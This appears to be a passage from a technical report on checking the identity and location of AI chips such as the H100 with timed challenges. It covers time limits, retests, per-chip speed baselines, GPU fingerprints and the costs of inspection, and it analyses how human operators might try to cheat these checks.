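Seshadri and colleagues suggest measuring the network delay just before each challenge, or every few seconds, and using the latest value. This would reduce false alarms, but it is risky if the operator might be cheating. An operator who delays every reply to these measurements by 100 milliseconds would gain 100 extra milliseconds to answer the challenge.

The verifier should therefore cap the allowance at the normal value for the declared site. A trusted server nearby could provide that value. If the measured delay is much longer, the verifier can postpone the test or treat the delay as suspicious.

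#### The distance that fits inside the limit

Longer tasks make network noise less important, but they also give an operator more time to send the challenge somewhere else. A limit 5% above the median leaves 100 milliseconds to spare on a 2-second task. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so it could go 10,000 kilometres and back in that time, and an equally fast chip on another continent could answer within the limit.

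In general, if the task takes the median genuine chip T milliseconds, an impostor with ratio r can meet a limit L from a distance of up to

100 km × (L − r) × T.

For an equally fast chip (r = 1) and a limit of 5%, this gives:

| Length of the task | Effect of 1 ms of network noise | Time to spare | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 ms | 1.4% | 3.6 ms | 360 km |
| 0.5 s | 0.2% | 25 ms | 2,500 km |
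| 2 s | 0.05% | 100 ms | 10,000 km |
| 10 s | 0.01% | 500 ms | anywhere on Earth |

These distances assume a perfectly straight cable and no delay in routers, so the real distances would be shorter. A signed ping is much more precise. Alpay and Alpay received a reply from a rented B200 in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 kilometres of the measuring station.

*SAGE* proposes to keep out remote GPUs by setting a time limit that leaves less spare time than the network delay. This works if the remote GPU is no faster than the genuine one. But a B200 has r = 0.44 against an H100, so it finishes the 71-millisecond task in 31 milliseconds. Even if the limit were exactly the H100's median time, the B200 would have 40 milliseconds left for the network delay and could be 4,000 kilometres away.

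The verifier can get most of the benefits of both long and short tasks against equally fast chips by splitting a 2-second challenge into 28 rounds of 71 milliseconds. It sends the random number for each round only after receiving the previous answer, and adds up the times. The detour then delays a remote chip 28 times. At a distance of 1,000 kilometres, the detours add 280 milliseconds, far more than the 100 milliseconds to spare. The greatest distance from which a remote chip can pass falls from 10,000 kilometres to about 360.

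Splitting the task brings back some of the network noise, but the fast and slow messages partly cancel out. If the delay in each round varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, the total delay has a standard deviation of √28 milliseconds, or about 5.3. That is 0.27% of 2 seconds, much less than the difference between chips. The chip is briefly idle between rounds, which could affect its clock speed, so the verifier should time the reference chips in the same way.

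### Three limits compared

The table compares limits of 5%, 20% and 50% for a verifier who expects an H100 SXM. The second and third columns are for the matrix test. The second assumes an 8% spread and a normal curve, and the third uses the rate of outliers in the oil-cooled cluster, about 0.6%. The last two columns include the earlier allowances for better software and overclocking. They leave out chips at least as fast as the H100 SXM, such as the B200 and the H200, because these pass at any limit.

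| Limit above the median | Healthy chips rejected per 100,000 | Slow outliers rejected per 100,000 | Slower chips that pass the matrix test | Slower chips that pass the read test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 37 | about 560, but possibly 70 to 2,000 | H100 PCIe | H20, Ascend 950DT |
| 20% | practically none | up to about 560 | the same | the same |
| 50% | practically none | few | H100 PCIe, Ascend 950DT | H20, Ascend 950DT, A100, probably the H100 PCIe |

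For the matrix test, raising the limit from 5% to 20% lets no additional chip pass on its own, while allowing for the slowest healthy chips and differences in cooling. A limit of about 15% would be safer than 20%, because the best grade of the Ascend 950DT takes an estimated 1.23 times as long as a genuine H100. That estimate assumes that genuine H100s reach their peak rate. If they sustain only 80% of it, this chip could pass at any limit. A genuine H100 capped at 500 watts would fail at either 15% or 20%, because it takes about 1.21 times as long as one at full power.

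A limit of 50% would pass nearly all the outliers but remove the advantage of using two tests, because the H100 PCIe would probably pass both. The A100 would still fail the matrix test, where its ratio is at least 1.7 under the most cautious assumptions.

The read test can have a tighter limit than the matrix test because genuine chips differ so little on it. A spread of 1% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19%, so a limit 5% above the median is about 27 standard deviations above it. That leaves plenty of room for network noise and small differences between machines.

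Against pools of weaker chips, the choice of task matters more than the exact limit. If the challenge is one large matrix product from a seed, five RTX 5090s can meet a 5% limit and four can meet a 20% limit. With a chain of small products, five RTX 5090s miss the 5%, 20% and 50% limits. Eight V100s with fast links take at least 1.2 times as long as the H100 on matrices with 2,048 rows, so a 5% limit excludes them, a 20% limit is borderline, and a 50% limit may let them through.

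For an H100, sensible starting values are therefore about 15% for the matrix test and 5% for the read test. A few hundred slow but genuine chips in a fleet of 100,000 might still fail. Dealing with those chips individually is better than raising the limit for the whole model.

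## Retesting failures and using a separate limit for each chip

A genuine chip can miss the time limit because something disturbed that particular run or because the chip is always slow. The time of one run is

T = m + e,

where m is the chip's own typical time and e is the disturbance in that run. A retest produces a new value of e but leaves m unchanged.

### What a retest can cure

Suppose each of 100,000 healthy chips has a 1% chance of missing the limit in any one run because of a disturbance. About 1,000 chips fail the first test. If the runs are independent, about ten of those also fail the second, and a given chip has a one-in-a-million chance (0.01³) of failing three in a row. But if the fleet also contains 560 chips that are always too slow, in line with the rate of outliers in the oil-cooled cluster, all of them fail all three tests.

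Large disturbances occur, but rarely. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compares three launches of the same software in 282 test settings. The standard deviation between launches was typically 0.4% of the average speed and exceeded 5% in only seven settings. In each of those seven, two launches agreed to within 0.4% and the other differed by 9–19%.

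Two of the seven came from the same slow launch, so repeating a challenge without restarting the software may repeat the problem. If half of the chips that fail a test also fail the next one for the same temporary reason, about 250 healthy chips in 100,000 fail three times. The operator should therefore restart the machine before each retest. The retest should follow soon afterward, because a delay of several days would give a cheating operator time to borrow a genuine chip.

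### How to count several runs

Retests also give an impostor more chances to pass. One that meets the limit in 20% of runs has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three runs and an 89% chance in ten. This only matters for impostors whose times are close to the limit. An H100 PCIe that takes about 1.5 times as long as the genuine chip on the read test will practically never meet a 5% limit, even with many retests.

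Drug makers are also tempted to repeat a test until it succeeds. The US drug regulator, the FDA, calls this "testing into compliance" in its guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). A verifier can adopt two rules from the guidance, which says laboratories should set the maximum number of retests in advance and count failed results unless the laboratory finds an error that explains them.

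The verifier also has to decide how to combine the runs. Suppose the limit is 1.15 times the model's median time, and each chip's run times have a standard deviation of 1% of that median. A slow genuine chip typically takes 1.13 times the median, and a fast impostor 1.17 times.

| Rule | Genuine chip fails | Impostor passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Best of three | 0.001% | 6.7% |
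| Median of three | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Average of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Taking the best of three launches nearly eliminates false rejections but triples false acceptances. Averaging reduces both errors because it divides the standard deviation by √3. But a single launch that is 19% slow raises the average of three by more than 6% and has little effect on the median, so the median is safer when the main problem is an occasional slow launch.

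An average can also hide disagreement between runs. The FDA gives the example of a drug that must contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, and so do results of 80, 85 and 105, but the second set mainly shows that the measurement is unreliable. The FDA accepts averaging if the laboratory fixes the number of repeats and the permitted variation beforehand. A verifier could likewise define one test as the median of three launches and investigate any set whose times differ by more than, say, 3%.

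#### Stopping when the answer is clear

In a sequential test, the number of runs depends on the results. Each run adds to a score, and the test ends when the score is high or low enough. In the example above, a run that takes x adds

400 × (x − 1.15).

The factor of 400 is the gap between the two typical times, 0.04, divided by the variance of one run, 0.01². For error rates of 0.1%, the chip passes when the score is −6.9 or lower and fails when it is +6.9 or higher. A first run of 1.13 scores −8, so the chip passes immediately, but a first run of 1.14 scores −4, so the verifier asks for another run.

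Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculate in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that this reduces testing by an average of 58% compared with a fixed number of runs if both error rates are 1%, and by 64% if both are 0.1%. They assume continuous measurement, so a test made up of whole runs reduces testing somewhat less.

The saving differs between genuine chips and impostors when the two error rates differ. For a false rejection rate of 0.001% and a false acceptance rate of 1%, the formulas that Doerks and colleagues use give a saving of 79% for a genuine chip and 48% for an impostor. Since nearly all the chips a verifier tests are genuine, the overall saving would be close to 79%.

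Sequential testing is most useful for chips whose speed varies a lot between runs. When the standard deviation is 4% instead of 1%, a fixed test needs 39 runs to keep errors to 0.1%, while a sequential test needs about 14 on average. For steadier chips, a fixed test of three runs is simpler and needs only slightly more runs. A sequential test also needs a maximum number of runs, and the verifier should never fail a chip on one run, because a single bad launch can push the score past +6.9.

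### Judging each chip against its own time

No retest rule helps a chip that is always slow. Instead, the verifier can time each chip under supervision before delivery and compare the chip's later times with this per-chip baseline. This removes m from the comparison, so the limit only has to allow for disturbances and gradual changes in the chip.

Suppose the median H100 takes one second on each test, and the verifier sets one limit of 1.50 seconds for all chips so that the slowest outliers pass. With a baseline for each chip, the verifier could instead set the limit 5% above that chip's own time. A median chip would have a limit of 1.05 seconds, and a chip that normally takes 1.10 seconds would have a limit of 1.155 seconds. The table shows what happens if someone replaces a median chip, with the same allowances for better software and overclocking as before.

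| Substitute | Limit 50% above the model's median | Limit 5% above the chip's own time |
|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | Probably passes both tests | Fails the read test |
| Ascend 950DT, best grade | Passes both tests | Fails the matrix test |
| A100 | Passes only the read test | Fails both tests |
| H200, B200 or a typical H100 | Passes both tests | Passes both tests |

The baseline excludes the H100 PCIe and the Ascend, each of which could have passed both tests without it. Excluding the Ascend still depends on genuine H100s running near their peak rate.

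Fleet-wide limits of 15% for the matrix test and 5% for the read test already exclude the same substitutes. The main benefit of baselines over these limits is that the few hundred slow chips can pass without a looser limit for everyone else. Baselines also widen the gap between the limit and the Ascend's estimated time on the matrix test from 0.08 to 0.18.

Baselines can't be used to identify which H100 responded, because nearly all healthy H100s are either faster than the median one or less than 5% slower.

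Slow chips are also easier to swap for substitutes, because their time limits are longer. A smuggler would choose to replace a faulty H100 with a baseline of 1.45 seconds and a limit of 1.52 seconds. The verifier should have such chips repaired before recording a baseline, and accept a very slow baseline only if the repair fails.

Timing a chip takes about 20 seconds, so the main burden is supervision. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* warns that profiling thousands of installed GPUs can take a lot of time and labour. The manufacturer could do it with less work during its existing tests before delivery.

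#### Why the baseline has to be taken at full speed

An operator benefits from a slow baseline because it makes every later limit longer. If someone caps an H100 at 500 watts during registration, its matrix time rises by a factor of 1.21. Its limit is then 1.21 × 1.05 = 1.27 times the median, which is long enough for the best Ascend to pass.

Heat can have an even larger effect. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Amazon finds slow servers in its training clusters, lists one GPU running at 1.93 GHz at 50°C and another at 1.38 GHz at 77°C. If a chip's baseline were measured at the lower clock speed, its matrix time could be 1.4 times what it should be.

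Such low speeds also occur in ordinary use. Golden and colleagues recorded average clock speeds between about 945 and 1,980 MHz on Meta's fully busy H100s. The verifier therefore can't use a chip's speed in service as its baseline. The supervised run needs the maker's full power limit, good cooling and no clock lock. It should also take place in the server the chip will ship in, because a baseline from a cold test bench could be too strict for a chip in a hot slot.

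### Recording a fingerprint before sale

A fingerprint could tell one H100 from another, which a speed baseline can't do. Tee and Happel's race with a secret random number, proposed in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, is meant to do this. The verifier compares each later answer with the chip's record from before the sale and checks the response time.

In their trial with 24 H200s, the researchers used eight of every ten results as the registered record and the other two as later answers. They assigned each answer to the chip with the closest record, measured by adding up the differences between the values. Accuracy was 98.8% with one run and 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%) with the better of two.

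Picking the right chip out of 24 is easier than the verifier's task, which is to accept or reject an answer that may come from an unregistered chip. Using the better of two runs also gives an impostor two chances to match. The trial couldn't measure that risk because every chip in it was registered.

Registration takes longer than measuring a speed baseline. A weekly test for five years needs 260 random numbers. Eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each number take 1.7 hours per chip, which costs about $3 at the rental price of an H100. Tee and Happel suggest preparing several functions, so that breaking one doesn't break the system. The verifier would have to register all of them before the sale, since a function invented later would have no trusted record to compare with.

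They also warn that an operator might overclock the chip or find a faster way to compute the fingerprint. The time saved could hide a longer journey over the network. Finishing 1% sooner saves 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in fibre to reach a chip 2,900 kilometres away and return. Speed baselines have the same weakness. If a chip's baseline is 1 second and it later finishes in 0.90 seconds, its operator has 0.15 seconds to spare instead of 0.05.

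#### Whether fingerprints last

Tee and Happel have not tested whether their fingerprints survive transport, restarts or changes in temperature. *DRAWNAPART* (2022), an earlier method that had trouble with restarts, identified ordinary computers and phones by timing their graphics chips through a web browser. When the researchers swapped the processors of two computers, the fingerprints moved with the processors, so the method was measuring the hardware.

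But after the computers restarted, accuracy was only 50.3%. Some devices kept their fingerprints, while others had a new one each time. A new browser version reduced accuracy from about 90% to 60%, although training on several versions restored it. Tee and Happel's function runs directly on the GPU, so browser updates wouldn't affect it, but driver updates might. Until someone repeats their test on the same chips after several months and many restarts, a failed fingerprint match is a reason to investigate a chip, not proof of a swap.

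### When a baseline goes out of date

A chip's speed is probably more stable than its fingerprint, since slow chips tend to stay slow, but several things can change it.

Transistors switch more slowly as they age. Designers can allow for this by setting the clock slightly slower than a new chip could handle. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that making each clock cycle 2.7% longer kept a neural-network circuit accurate almost until the end of its life. A chip with this kind of margin may show no slowdown for years.

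Estimates of how much chips slow with age vary widely. *Aging-aware CPU Core Management for Embodied Carbon Amortization in Cloud LLM Inference* (2025) cites a worst case in which an older type of processor loses 30% of its clock speed in ten years. If the loss were steady, it would use up a 5% allowance in about 19 months. Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues measured 298 reprogrammable chips at a particle accelerator and found a median slowdown of 0.064% in 280 days (*Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor*, 2024). At that rate, the chips would slow by only 0.4% in five years.

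The measured figure is more convincing because it comes from hardware in use, but AI chips may run hotter and under heavier loads than the chips at the accelerator. Retiming a sample of chips under supervision each year would answer the question for a given model.

**Repairs and new faults.** A repair can make a chip faster and leave its old baseline too generous, as new thermal pads would have done for the overheating servers that Richart and colleagues tested. A baseline can also become too strict if a fault develops later, as happened to one server in their study during the second campaign. The verifier should record a new baseline after any repair that affects speed.

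**New cooling or drivers.** These usually affect many chips at once. For drivers, the verifier can avoid retiming every chip by storing each baseline as a ratio b, the chip's own time divided by the median of the reference chips on the same day. The limit is then

1.05 × b × the reference chips' current median.

If a new driver makes all chips 3% faster, the reference median falls by about 3% and every limit falls with it. A new cooling system affects only one site, so the verifier has to retime some of that site's chips under supervision.

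Only a supervised run should be able to raise a baseline. If the verifier replaced the baseline with the latest accepted time, an operator could make a chip 1% slower each month and every answer would still pass. After 16 months, the limit would have risen from 1.05 to 1.23 times the median, high enough for the best Ascend to pass.

### What to do after repeated failures

Amazon's system is a useful model because it starts with steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse. Liu and colleagues compare each server with others on the same job and flag it only if several measurements stay abnormal. A slowdown of about 10% can wait until the job next saves its progress, while one of 20% or more leads to immediate replacement. The suspect server then goes through one to two hours of separate tests. If the same server goes through this process three times in a week, staff replace it.

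The system wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 healthy samples and missed 78 of 1,000 bad ones. That may be acceptable when a false alarm only leads to more tests. But a 12.4% false alarm rate would mean 12,400 accusations for a verifier with 100,000 chips, so such a flag alone can't justify a physical inspection.

A verifier could respond to a failure in four steps:

1. Check the logged power cap, clock speed, temperature and driver version. The operator corrects any wrong setting and restarts the machine.
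2. Repeat the test soon after the restart, and once more at an unexpected time within the next few days. Keep all the results.
3. If the chip fails all three tests, send someone to supervise another run at short notice. If the chip is genuine but slow, the operator tries to repair it and the verifier records a new baseline.
4. During the same visit, inspect the chip itself, including its model, serial number and cooling. A visitor can easily tell an H100 from a stack of gaming cards.

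The inspection is necessary even if the chip passes the supervised run. An operator with enough warning could bring the genuine chip back before the visit, and the pass after three failures would then look as if it came from correcting a setting. Shipping records and the data centre's access logs might reveal such a swap.

#### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a visit costs $1,000 per chip and impostors have replaced 10 chips in a fleet of 100,000. As before, 1,000 healthy chips fail a single test by chance and 560 are always too slow for the fleet-wide limit. When each chip's limit is based on its own baseline, assume that the 560 pass but 50 other chips fail because they have developed new faults. The table shows the cost of one round of testing if every impostor fails.

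| When the verifier sends someone | Genuine chips visited | Total cost | Cost per impostor found |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one failure | 1,560 | $1.57 million | $157,000 |
| After three failures | 560 | $570,000 | $57,000 |
| After three failures, with baselines | 50 | $60,000 | $6,000 |

Retesting removes the 1,000 chance failures but uses some chip time. Giving each chip its own baseline removes most of the remaining failures and brings the cost of finding an impostor below a year's rent for an H100, which is about $13,600.

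The verifier can get most of this saving without a baseline for every chip. If visitors record one for each slow chip they find, the first round costs $570,000, or $5.70 per chip in the fleet, and later rounds cost about as much as in the last row. But if 2% of chips are slow outliers, the upper end of the earlier estimate, the first round costs about $2 million. Timing every chip before delivery could then be cheaper if supervision costs less than about $20 per chip.
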